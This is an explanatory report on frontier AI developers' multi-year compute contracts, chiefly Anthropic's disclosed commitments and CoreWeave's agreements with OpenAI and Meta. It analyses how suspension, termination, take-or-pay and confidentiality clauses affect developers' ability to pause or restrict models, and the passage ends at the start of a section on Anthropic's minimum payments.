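# Long-term compute contracts of frontier AI developers and what they mean for safety commitments

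## What the contracts are and what they could put at risk

Frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable AI models, buy most of their computing power from other companies under contracts that run for years. This computing power, known as "compute", includes specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they use. Developers need it both to train models and to run them for customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed its shares in November 2026, has committed to spend about $900.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Much of the rest is spread over the years to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by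 Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

The same developers have made safety commitments, which are public promises to pause, delay, restrict or secure a model under given conditions. Many of the contracts require the developer to pay even for capacity it doesn't use, so stopping costs money. Some also let the supplier switch off the machines or end the contract. Whether a developer can keep its promises depends on the clauses in its contracts, which vary a good deal between suppliers.

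### Why developers rent

A large AI data centre costs billions of dollars before it earns anything. When a developer rents capacity, the supplier raises that money and builds the data centre, and the developer pays as the capacity arrives. Even so, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 58% of its revenue, according to calculations by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

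Developers sign multi-year contracts because they fear running short of compute. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*, drawing on a Reuters report, describes a draft prospectus in which Anthropic told investors that demand for advanced AI would probably exceed the supply of compute. Anthropic has been buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The alternative is to rent at short notice. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion doing so in the third quarter, at prices it called significantly higher than those in its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its swing from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million mainly to these purchases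 and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. A developer that expects to grow thus has good reason to sign long contracts, but in doing so it gives up the ability to shrink.

Compute supply has several layers. The first is the chip, which may be a graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia or AMD, Amazon's Trainium, or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), which Broadcom produces. Someone must then own or lease a building with enough power and cooling, and a cloud provider runs the machines and sells their use as a service. Lenders finance all of these layers. Google provides the chip, the building and the service itself. Oracle depends on others for more of the chain. It runs the Abilene campus where, by its own account, OpenAI trained its Astra model, is waiting for Nvidia racks for a second campus at Shackelford, and raised $20 billion in debt and equity in November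 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

Lenders can lose money if a developer stops paying for its compute. In a $63 billion deal of 26 October 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5% of the amount outstanding and the equipment's resale price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays reporting by Fortune. To use invented figures, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment resold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the financiers would be $11 billion short.

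### The forms of contract and their terms

In the simplest contract, for reserved capacity, the customer pays a fixed fee and the supplier sets aside a stated amount of computing capacity for a stated period. Under a minimum spending commitment, the customer promises to spend a certain total over some years and pays any shortfall, which lawyers call a true-up. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon work this way. Under a chip lease, the customer rents the hardware and needs somewhere to put it. A data-centre lease covers the building, the power connection and the cooling, and the tenant supplies the chips. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic has begun leasing computing capacity directly while other companies provide the property, power and day-to-day operation. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, the aim is to depend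 less on suppliers that compete with Anthropic.

Any of these forms can include a take-or-pay obligation, which requires the customer to pay for contracted capacity whether or not it uses it. Suppose a developer reserves capacity at $100 million a month for three years, then stops all training for two months and leaves the machines idle. It still owes the full $3.6 billion, including $200 million for the idle months. A make-up right, which lets a customer use later the unused capacity it has paid for, would recover some of that value, provided the supplier has machines free when the developer resumes training.

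Now suppose the same developer pays only for what it uses, with a minimum of $1.2 billion a year. The two idle months cut its spending to $1.0 billion, so it owes the remaining $200 million as a true-up. With a minimum of $900 million, it would owe nothing extra. The gap between the minimum and the developer's planned spending therefore determines how long it can pause without paying for compute it doesn't use, and a supplier that needs predictable income will want that gap to be small.

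Other clauses govern when each party may stop performing. Termination for convenience lets a party end the contract without any fault by the other side, usually after a notice period. Without that right, a customer can typically leave early only for an uncured material breach, meaning a serious failure that the supplier had the chance to fix but did not. A suspension right lets the supplier cut off service temporarily while the contract stays in force. One common ground is a breach of the acceptable use policy, the supplier's rules on what customers may do with its machines. Force majeure excuses a party that cannot perform because of events outside its control. A developer that chose to pause for safety would have trouble invoking it, because the pause was its own decision, but a pause on government orders might qualify, depending on the wording.

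Suppliers report contracted revenue they have not yet earned as "remaining performance obligations", often called backlog. Amazon's cloud business reported a backlog of roughly $578 billion at the end of September 2026. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of it.

### The largest agreements

Headline figures for these contracts mix minimums and ceilings. A minimum is the least the developer will pay if the supplier delivers. A ceiling, which announcements usually phrase as "up to", is the most the developer might pay if the supplier delivers all the capacity and neither side ends the contract early.

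Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus. Tom's Hardware tabulated them from the version of 26 October 2026, and Sean from the amended version of 2 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* notes that OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027. OpenAI has published no comparable document, so its figures come from an announcement by CoreWeave (2025), a specialist cloud company, and those for Oracle come from Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025).

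| Developer and supplier | Stated sum | Kind of figure | Period | Can the developer cancel? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI – Oracle | $300 billion | Reported total | Five years | Not stated | Observer |
| OpenAI – CoreWeave | About $22.4 billion, from three agreements | Ceiling | Not stated | Not stated | CoreWeave |
| Anthropic – Broadcom (TPU leases) | About $161.2 billion before interest | Fixed rent | Five-year leases, starting in 2026 and 2027 | No, except on default | Tom's Hardware |
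| Anthropic – Google | $121.3 billion | Minimum | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only for Google's uncured material breach | Sean, Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic – Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion | Estimate | Delivery 2028 to 2031 | Not stated | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic – SpaceX | $120.5 billion | Ceiling | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending January and March 2027; SpaceX has the same right | Tom's Hardware |
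| Anthropic – Amazon | $110.0 billion | Minimum | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only for Amazon's uncured material breach | Sean |
| Anthropic – Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Minimum | November 2026 to June 2033 | Only for Microsoft's breach, or for capacity not yet delivered | Sean |
| Anthropic – Nscale | $44.6 billion | Ceiling | Into 2033 | Only for missed delivery or availability targets, or uncured material breach | Tom's Hardware |
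| Anthropic – Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Approximate total | Into 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda fails to secure a building in time; otherwise only for Lambda's breach or missed delivery | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic – AMD | Over $20 billion | Estimate, no fixed sum | First capacity in 2027 | Only for AMD's uncured material breach | Tom's Hardware |

Anthropic's contracts with Google and SpaceX are listed at almost the same amount, but the Google contract would make it much harder for Anthropic to stop. Anthropic owes Google the whole $121.3 billion if Google delivers the capacity, whereas it can leave the SpaceX contract in 2027 after paying a small part of the maximum.

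Most of Anthropic's commitments resemble the Google contract. In the September draft, Anthropic said that about 80% of the $518 billion it then planned to spend was non-cancellable or had to be paid regardless, CNA reports. The total in the amended prospectus is larger, at $895.4 billion. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of this is in arrangements that either carry termination rights or depend on the other side's financing, facilities or approvals. The total also excludes a further $150–175 billion of possible payments under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

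OpenAI's total commitments are much harder to calculate. By October 2025 it had also announced deals for six gigawatts of computing power with AMD and ten with Nvidia, but those figures can't be converted into dollars without a price. It buys cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon as well.

### Suppliers that compete and suppliers that do not

CoreWeave, Oracle, Lambda and Nscale supply infrastructure but don't build frontier models. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX sell compute to companies whose models compete with their own. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft resell Claude to their customers, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic warned in the draft prospectus that these three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

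The difference matters when a developer pauses, because a competing supplier still collects its minimum payment while its own models gain on the developer's. If the contract fixes an amount of money rather than particular machines, the supplier may also be able to use the idle chips for its own training. The pause would then shift computing to another company without reducing the total.

A supplier with other uses for its chips loses the least by relaxing a customer's contract, so it could be more lenient in a renegotiation. A pure infrastructure company has no rival model to favour, but if it has borrowed against one customer's payments, it may be unable to forgive any of them.

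### Four kinds of safety commitment

A developer may promise to pause training when a model becomes too dangerous or its safeguards fall behind. Anthropic wrote in the amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" one threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework of safety rules. The threshold is dramatically faster progress attributable to AI, and Rijo explains that reaching it would trigger extra safety rules.

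Training and research take most of the compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that, together with internal use, they accounted for at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Under take-or-pay contracts, Anthropic would owe that money even if it paused training. But it runs its compute as one shared pool, and customers have wanted more than it could supply, so it could probably sell much of the freed capacity. In those conditions, a training pause would hurt Anthropic more by letting rivals gain ground than through money lost on the contracts.

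Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower improvement of AI capabilities. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as showing that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

Withholding a model, or withdrawing one already on sale, strains a developer's finances more, because the developer loses the revenue but still owes the compute bill. Some of the funding behind the contracts adds to the strain. Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes (loans that the holder can exchange for shares) to cover lease payments. UA.News reports that the notes carry 9% interest, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).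 A developer that held back its best model for a year could miss such targets and have to pay more for funding just when it had less revenue. Partly restricting access costs less. In November 2026, Anthropic released two variants of one model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and limited Mythos to vetted organisations.

Refusing certain uses, such as weapons design or mass surveillance, leaves few machines idle, so minimum payments put little pressure on a developer to allow them. The larger risk is that the supplier might suspend service or leave, either because it objects to the developer's policy or because someone with power over it does. Resale is another source of pressure, since a cloud company's own customers may want the uses that the developer refuses. An acceptable use policy can help the developer if it bans the same uses.

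Developers pay for security and testing from the same cash that covers their compute bills. Contracts fix the compute bill but usually not the safety budget, so the safety budget is easier to cut in a bad year. Anthropic is not under that pressure at present. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit at the end of September 2026, about twice what falls due in the following twelve months. Testing also needs compute. A developer that keeps its model on rented machines relies on the supplier's security as well as its own.

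Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some protection if they choose to be cautious at the company's expense. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the directors' duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. This duty does not reduce what the company owes Google or Broadcom.

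The same three questions therefore apply to every contract: who can stop the computing, who pays during the stop, and who would know about it? A developer can always leave its machines idle, but a supplier can stop the computing only if it has a right to suspend service or a way out of the contract. Under a minimum commitment, the developer pays during the stop. If the contract can be ended on 90 days' notice, the loss passes to the supplier once the notice period ends. Outsiders may learn very little about a stop. Until Anthropic filed its prospectus, its deals with Google and Amazon appeared in those suppliers' accounts only as part of much larger totals, as Cape Fear Advisors pointed out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A pause of a few weeks would not have been visible in those accounts.

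## OpenAI and CoreWeave: the contract clause by clause

OpenAI publishes little about its compute contracts, but its supplier CoreWeave is a listed company and files important contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One of them is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave signed on 7 and 8 May 2025. It sets the general rules for who may stop the service, who pays when it stops and what either company may tell outsiders. CoreWeave removed some passages before filing it, including many of the deadlines and the sum OpenAI would owe if CoreWeave ended the contract. Any conclusion about who pays for a pause therefore relies on the visible text and could change if the removed passages were known.

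### Three deals and two agreements

OpenAI could pay CoreWeave about $22.4 billion under three deals made in 2025. The first, which CoreWeave (2025) announced in March, is worth up to $11.9 billion, and OpenAI received $350 million of CoreWeave stock as part of it. A deal in May added up to $4.0 billion, and one in September added up to $6.5 billion. The March deal runs to October 2030 and the May deal to April 2029, according to *CoreWeave gets additional $4B commitment from OpenAI, boosting deal to nearly $16B* (2025). The September deal runs to 31 May 2031, according to annual report excerpts in *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*. CoreWeave earns this money only if it delivers the capacity and keeps it available, a condition it attached to its whole backlog in its quarterly results (Business Wire, 2025).

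The May agreement covers $6.5 billion of this money and perhaps $10.5 billion, in either case less than half of the total. The annual report places the $6.5 billion deal under it. The $4.0 billion deal dates from the same month, so it probably belongs there too, though CoreWeave's statements do not confirm this. The $11.9 billion deal falls under an earlier master services agreement, dated 7 March 2025, whose terms may differ. That agreement has at least one amendment, according to a CoreWeave loan document on Boardroom Alpha, a site that republishes company filings.

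A master services agreement is a framework that the customer signs once before buying capacity through separate order forms. These forms set the number and type of machines, the fees and the payment dates. CoreWeave's filing does not include them, so the prices and quantities are missing. If two documents conflict, section 13(e) gives priority to the order form, then the exhibits, then the body of the agreement, then the technical documentation. An order form could therefore override almost any clause in the visible text.

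The visible part of the agreement contains no take-or-pay clause. It defines "reserved instances" as the exclusive use of a specified amount and type of computing equipment, and leaves the fees to the order forms. The evidence for take-or-pay comes from CoreWeave's general practice. *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated* quotes the annual report, in which the company wrote that its committed contracts are "typically" take-or-pay and that customers often pay part of the price in advance. OpenAI's order forms very likely follow this pattern, but nobody outside the two companies and their lenders and advisers can check.

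CoreWeave sells OpenAI "bare metal" under the agreement. CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, from its March 2025 stock market listing, describes this as machines without the layer of software that usually divides a computer between several users, so the customer works directly on the hardware. CoreWeave supplies and maintains the machines, and OpenAI runs everything on them. CoreWeave has therefore met its obligations once the machines are working and available, whatever OpenAI does with them, even if it pauses its work.

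### When CoreWeave may switch the machines off

Section 2(d) begins with a ban. CoreWeave may not suspend OpenAI's access at any time for any reason, apart from a short list of exceptions:

- a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires CoreWeave to do so
- a legally binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave or its affiliates
- planned outages that both companies have agreed
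- force majeure

Section 11(a) adds unpaid fees as a ground for suspension. The agreement also mentions suspension at OpenAI's request, under security standards that CoreWeave left out of the filing.

The two exceptions for public authorities are narrow. CoreWeave has no right to cut OpenAI off merely because an official asks it to. A regulator must have authority over CoreWeave itself, so an agency with power only over AI developers would need a court or a law enforcement body to issue an order to CoreWeave. When either exception applies, CoreWeave must tell OpenAI immediately (unless the law forbids it), suspend the service only for as long as the order requires, and use its best efforts to restore it. If the order comes from a court or law enforcement, CoreWeave must also cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests for help in challenging it.

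While a suspension under section 2(d) lasts, OpenAI owes nothing for the service it does not receive. There is one exception. If a public authority has ordered the suspension, and the sole cause is something OpenAI did in breach of the agreement, the fees continue. (The sentence that creates this exception refers to section 2(c), which deals with maintenance. That is evidently a slip, because the list of grounds is in 2(d).)

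The contract is surprisingly lenient about unpaid bills. CoreWeave can suspend service only over fees that OpenAI does not dispute in good faith, and only after giving notice and waiting for a period whose length is not public. OpenAI owes no fees for the time service is suspended, so CoreWeave would lose income by suspending it and would probably do so only as a step towards ending the contract.

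CoreWeave also risks liability if it breaks the ban. The agreement caps damages at an undisclosed amount and excludes most claims for lost revenue, but neither limit applies to wilful misconduct or gross negligence. If CoreWeave knowingly cut OpenAI off without one of the permitted grounds, OpenAI could argue that neither limit applied and claim the revenue it lost.

The ban has two opposite effects on safety commitments. It protects OpenAI's decisions to withhold a model or refuse a particular use, because CoreWeave, its investors and its other customers cannot have the machines switched off in protest. It also prevents CoreWeave from stopping a training run that it considers dangerous.

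### Misuse of the machines

In its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave gave up a supplier's usual power to cut off a customer for breaking the acceptable use policy. Under section 9(c), if OpenAI or its users use the service unlawfully or violate the policy, CoreWeave's sole remedy is an indemnity, and it may not terminate the agreement or an order form for that reason.

The indemnity is OpenAI's promise to defend CoreWeave against third-party claims and to pay the resulting damages and legal costs. If nobody brings a claim against CoreWeave, a violation costs OpenAI nothing under this clause. CoreWeave removed the list of claims that the indemnity covers, but section 8(a) shows that the list includes unlawful use and policy violations. That section exempts OpenAI's indemnity for both from the general cap on damages. The contract therefore sets no limit on OpenAI's liability for such claims,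 which gives OpenAI a financial reason to follow the law and the policies even though CoreWeave cannot cut off its service.

Other clauses follow the same design. Section 3(a) lists the documents whose material violation counts as a material breach. The list leaves out the acceptable use policy, and this looks deliberate because the sentence just before the list mentions it. Section 3(b) leaves OpenAI to deal with offending users by making commercially reasonable efforts to suspend their access once it learns of a violation.

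Under this contract, CoreWeave can't be relied on as a check on OpenAI. If CoreWeave's engineers came to believe that OpenAI was training a model too dangerous to build, the company would still have to keep the machines running unless OpenAI had stopped paying or CoreWeave received a binding order. It could not easily check the suspicion either, because section 4(a) forbids it to look at OpenAI's data on the machines except where a law or legal demand makes that necessary. There is a case for these limits, because a company that rents out servers has no special expertise in judging AI models and could use a broad right to police its customers to put pressure on them.

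The protection has two weak points. First, section 9(c) preserves each side's right to terminate the agreement in accordance with its terms. This most naturally means that CoreWeave can still terminate on other grounds, such as unpaid fees, but CoreWeave might argue that it can also terminate over an act that violated the acceptable use policy if the same act breached a separate duty. Second, the policy is an exhibit, and exhibits outrank the body of the agreement. If the policy contained a right to suspend service, that right might prevail over the ban in section 2(d). The ban on termination is safer because section 9(c) applies regardless of anything to the contrary elsewhere in the agreement.

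OpenAI's promises about security depend more on CoreWeave's cooperation than its promises about use do. OpenAI must secure its own environment, and CoreWeave must secure the systems underneath. OpenAI may test CoreWeave's defences, including by trying to break in, as long as it gives CoreWeave the results. Section 4(g) treats a request for protection stricter than the current standards as a request for a new feature. CoreWeave must provide it, at cost plus a margin, unless that would be technologically or commercially impracticable. If the companies disagree about what is practicable, they have ten days to meet and look for an alternative. To keep a commitment to tighten security before training a riskier model, OpenAI would therefore have to place a further order, pay more and possibly negotiate.

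### How the contract can end

The unredacted text gives neither company a right to terminate for convenience. Under section 10(b), either can end the agreement if the other becomes insolvent, or commits a material breach and fails to cure it within a redacted period. A company making its best efforts to cure a breach gets longer, unless the breach is an unpaid bill. The order forms and a redacted sentence in section 10(b) could add other termination rights.

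Section 10(d) states what OpenAI must pay if CoreWeave terminates the contract for non-payment, but CoreWeave removed the part of the sentence that gives the amount. The sum could be large, because the surrounding text describes how CoreWeave must reduce it. CoreWeave has to use its best efforts to transfer or sell the servers it had set aside for OpenAI, though not on commercially unreasonable terms, and subtract the revenue from OpenAI's debt. As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI owed $3 billion and CoreWeave sold the servers for $1 billion, OpenAI would still have to pay $2 billion. If OpenAI thinks CoreWeave isn't trying hard enough, the two chief executives must agree on the proper level of effort.

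It is less clear whether OpenAI's debt shrinks if CoreWeave keeps the servers and rents them to someone else, which CoreWeave might well prefer while compute is scarce. The agreement lists this option separately from transferring or selling the servers, and mentions only "transfers or sales" when it describes the revenue that reduces the debt. OpenAI would argue that a new rental is a kind of transfer. It is also uncertain whether the cap on damages limits the debt. The cap does not apply to fees under section 11, but the termination payment is in section 10, so this exception may not cover it.

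Under section 10(e), CoreWeave must keep providing the service for a transition period after either side terminates the contract. The period's minimum and maximum lengths are redacted, but OpenAI can ask for a shorter one. OpenAI must pay for the service it receives during that time and cannot refuse it to avoid the fees. CoreWeave must continue even after terminating for non-payment, subject to a condition that it redacted from the filing. Termination is therefore unlikely to cut OpenAI off from these machines suddenly, unless OpenAI could not meet the redacted condition.

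### Shortage of money and events outside anyone's control

Section 11(c) obliges OpenAI to warn CoreWeave in writing if it cannot pay its fees or projects that it will be unable to pay them within the next four months. The duty begins as soon as OpenAI knows that this is reasonably likely. A short training pause would not trigger it while OpenAI had plenty of cash, but a long halt to sales of its best models might, since OpenAI would lose revenue and still have to pay its bills. CoreWeave redacted the sentence that follows the definition. That sentence may set out what CoreWeave can do after a warning, such as demand a deposit. If so, a safety decision that strained OpenAI's finances would have consequences well before OpenAI missed a payment.

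The force majeure clause, section 13(c), excuses failures and delays by either company, except in meeting payment obligations. It covers war, pandemics, power and internet failures, government actions or restrictions, and similar unforeseeable events. The event must be outside the control of the company that invokes the clause, impossible to circumvent by reasonable means, and not the result of that company's negligence.

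When force majeure prevents CoreWeave from providing part or all of the service, OpenAI owes no fees for what is missing until CoreWeave has fully restored it. If the failure or delay lasts thirty consecutive days, OpenAI may terminate the affected order form and recover any prepaid fees that CoreWeave has not yet earned. The clause gives CoreWeave no matching right to terminate. CoreWeave therefore loses fees when a power failure shuts down a data centre, but OpenAI must still pay if a crisis leaves it unable to use working machines.

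### What each company may tell outsiders

Section 6(a) makes the agreement's existence confidential, along with its terms and those of the order forms. Section 6(d) allows disclosure when a court, government body or law requires it, but the company making the disclosure must try to warn the other in advance and reveal no more than necessary. CoreWeave also agreed not to include the terms in any SEC filing without OpenAI's written consent, which OpenAI may not unreasonably withhold. OpenAI therefore had a say in whether the public would see the May agreement. The filing does not show whether OpenAI asked for particular passages to stay hidden.

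CoreWeave would probably notice a pause. Section 4(i) lets it collect statistics on how much of the capacity is in use, as long as they don't reveal OpenAI's data. It could see that usage had dropped but would have trouble proving what the machines had been used for. If OpenAI switched them from training to answering ChatGPT users, usage might stay almost as high as before.

CoreWeave could not freely share what it knew about OpenAI's use of the machines. Confidential information includes business and technical information that one company obtains by observing the other, which would probably cover this knowledge. The visible exceptions do not cover voluntary reports to a regulator or the press, though a regulator with the legal power to demand the information could obtain it. OpenAI could also waive its right to secrecy and let CoreWeave confirm that machines were idle. A developer that wanted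 to convince outsiders that it had paused could easily offer such a waiver, but the contract does not require one.

### Three ways of stopping, and who pays

Suppose first that OpenAI decides its safeguards are not good enough and stops all training for two months. CoreWeave keeps the machines running and available, and OpenAI still owes the fees. Section 2(d) does not cancel the fees, because CoreWeave has not suspended anything, and force majeure does not apply to OpenAI's own decision. The pause also breaks no visible clause. OpenAI must pay for the machines but does not have to train on them, so CoreWeave gains no right to terminate as long as OpenAI keeps paying.

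OpenAI could reduce the waste by using the machines for other work. Section 2(a) allows it and its affiliates to use them for their business, including services for their own customers, so they could run existing models or safety tests. Section 3(c) forbids subletting and resale unless both sides agree, so OpenAI would need CoreWeave's consent to rent the idle servers to another company.

OpenAI might also be able to negotiate a pause with CoreWeave, because the grounds for suspension include planned outages that both companies have agreed to, with maintenance as only one example. If CoreWeave agreed to shut down some machines for two months, OpenAI would not owe fees for them during that time under section 2(d), unless the order form or the new agreement provided otherwise. CoreWeave would have little reason to accept this without compensation. A shutdown that OpenAI requested on its own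 under the security standards might not cancel the fees, since section 2(d) cancels them only for suspensions under that section. The order forms could also reduce the cost of a pause by letting OpenAI make up the unused time later or by basing part of the price on usage.

Suppose a regulator orders only OpenAI to stop training. OpenAI would almost certainly still have to pay. The order does not prevent CoreWeave from supplying the machines and gives CoreWeave no right to suspend them, so the fees continue as if OpenAI had paused by choice. Force majeure includes government actions, but section 13(c) does not excuse the duty to pay.

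OpenAI's best argument would rest on the right to terminate after thirty days. The clause refers to "any failure or delay" that force majeure causes, without saying whose. OpenAI could claim that its own inability to train was such a failure and try to terminate the order form. But OpenAI never promised CoreWeave that it would train, so stopping would not be a failure to perform any obligation. New York law, which governs the agreement, also has a doctrine called frustration of purpose, which can release a party when an unforeseeable event destroys the whole point of a contract. Courts apply it narrowly, and OpenAI would find it hard to invoke while it could still use the machines to serve customers.

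The answer changes if the regulator orders CoreWeave to cut OpenAI off. If the order is binding and the regulator has authority over CoreWeave, CoreWeave may suspend the service, and OpenAI's fees lapse. CoreWeave bears the loss and still owes interest on the money it borrowed to buy the machines. It would presumably also have to reserve the machines for OpenAI, since OpenAI has paid for exclusive use and the agreement treats the suspension as temporary. If the order also qualified as force majeure, OpenAI could terminate the order form after thirty days and recover its unused prepayments, and CoreWeave could lose the rest of the contract.

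The exception for OpenAI's own breach could reverse this result. OpenAI must obey all applicable laws, so the fees would continue if the regulator acted only because OpenAI had used the machines illegally. But because the exception includes the word "solely", OpenAI would owe nothing for the period of the suspension if the regulator acted as a precaution or because CoreWeave's security was also deficient.

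Even in a clear case of illegal use, OpenAI could contest the fees on two grounds. First, it could cite section 9(c), which makes the indemnity CoreWeave's only remedy for unlawful use. CoreWeave would answer that the fees are the price of the contract, not a remedy. Second, OpenAI could rely on the force majeure clause, which cancels fees for interrupted service and makes no exception for a customer that caused the interruption. A court might well prefer the more specific rule in section 2(d), but the text doesn't settle the point.

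Who receives an order therefore matters as much as what it requires. Banning OpenAI from training and ordering CoreWeave to shut down the machines might halt the same work for two months, but OpenAI would bear the cost of the ban and CoreWeave the cost of the shutdown. If OpenAI expected a government to intervene, it would have a financial reason to hope that the order went to CoreWeave. CoreWeave would have a financial reason to fight that order and, if it came from a court or law enforcement, a contractual duty to help OpenAI fight it too.

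### The same clauses in CoreWeave's contract with Meta

Some of these terms are CoreWeave's usual ones, and OpenAI negotiated others. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, which also develops AI models, helps to tell them apart. The two companies signed it in December 2023, about seventeen months before the OpenAI agreement, and CoreWeave filed it with similar redactions.

| | CoreWeave–OpenAI, May 2025 | CoreWeave–Meta, December 2023 |
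|---|---|---|
| Suspension for reasons other than payment | Only for binding orders, agreed outages or force majeure | At CoreWeave's sole discretion, for emergency maintenance, security or government demands |
| Fees during such a suspension | Lapse, unless OpenAI's breach was the sole cause of an official order | No general right to stop paying |
| Violation of the acceptable use policy | Indemnity only; CoreWeave may not terminate | A breach of the agreement, with no ban on termination |
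| Payment if CoreWeave terminates | Hidden | All remaining fees, minus revenue from transferring or selling the servers |
| Service after termination | Continues for a hidden period | No transition period |
| Force majeure | Excuses both sides; fees lapse at once; customer may leave after 30 days | Excuses CoreWeave only; fees lapse, and Meta may leave, after hidden periods |
| Warning of inability to pay | Required for shortfalls up to four months ahead | Not required |
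| Sale of one company to the other's competitor | No right to leave in the visible text | The other company may terminate |

The clauses the two contracts share are probably CoreWeave's standard terms. Both contracts give the order forms precedence over everything else, bar the customer from withholding payments to offset money CoreWeave owes it, and allow termination for insolvency or an uncured material breach but not for convenience. The passage on transferring and selling servers after termination is almost identical, including the uncertainty about rent from a new customer. OpenAI added a requirement that CoreWeave use its best efforts to find a buyer, whereas under Meta's contract CoreWeave only "may" look for one.

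OpenAI also seems to have rejected the standard penalty for a customer in breach during negotiations. The Meta contract has a clause on term, then one on termination for cause, then one that makes Meta pay all remaining fees if CoreWeave terminates. OpenAI's agreement follows the same order but has the words "intentionally omitted" in place of the payment clause. Lawyers commonly use that phrase when they strike out a clause and want to keep the numbering. The hidden text in section 10(d) presumably contains whatever the companies agreed instead, which could be milder or merely more detailed.

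The contracts' differences over misuse matter most for safety. CoreWeave could treat a serious violation of the acceptable use policy as a material breach by Meta, wait for the cure period to expire, end the service and bill Meta for the rest of the term. It might also be able to change the policy during the term, because the Meta contract defines it as the one on CoreWeave's website and attaches the version current at signing. OpenAI's contract refers only to the form in the exhibit. CoreWeave therefore has power over Meta that it lacks over OpenAI, and could use it to stop a dangerous project or to pressure Meta for worse reasons.

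Meta is also worse off than OpenAI if a government orders CoreWeave to cut off service. CoreWeave may suspend Meta's service "without incurring obligation or liability", and the visible text cancels Meta's fees only after force majeure has lasted for a period whose length is redacted. Meta would probably have to pay for at least the start of an interruption during which OpenAI would not be charged.

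Some differences favour Meta. Only OpenAI must give warning of financial trouble, which makes sense because Meta is a large and profitable public company. CoreWeave's annual report, excerpted in *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, names OpenAI as an example when discussing private customers that may carry a higher risk of insolvency. OpenAI also lacks Meta's visible right to leave if a direct competitor buys CoreWeave, although CoreWeave removed a sentence from the relevant clause.

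We can only guess why CoreWeave conceded so much on suspension and misuse. It had good reason to want OpenAI as a customer, since the relationship could ease its dependence on Microsoft, which accounted for nearly two-thirds of its revenue in 2024 (Ludlow, 2025, *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal*). The type of service may also have mattered. The Meta contract covers a wider range of cloud services, including some in which CoreWeave runs more of the software and so has more need to intervene in an emergency. With only two contracts to compare, we cannot tell how much each factor mattered.

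Meta has kept using the older agreement. On 31 March 2026, it placed a new order worth about $21 billion under that agreement, according to the filing that Boardroom Alpha (2026) republished. Either Meta found the stricter terms acceptable, or it changed them in the order form, which takes precedence and which CoreWeave may keep confidential.

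## Anthropic with Amazon, Google and Microsoft: minimum payments to suppliers that also compete

Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its competitors and resellers, whereas CoreWeave does not compete with its customer OpenAI. Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's largest investors. Anthropic made the main terms of its contracts with them public on 26 October 2026, when it published its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares in the United States. It filed amended versions on 2 and 10 November.

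Anthropic disclosed the sums and the main exit rights, but apparently not the cloud contracts themselves. Among the 33 exhibits to the October version, Rijo lists five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and one chip lease, but no cloud service contract with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Outsiders can therefore estimate what a pause would cost under Anthropic's cloud contracts, but can't tell whether a supplier could impose one. By contrast, the clause that limits when CoreWeave may switch off OpenAI's machines is public.

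### The minimum payments

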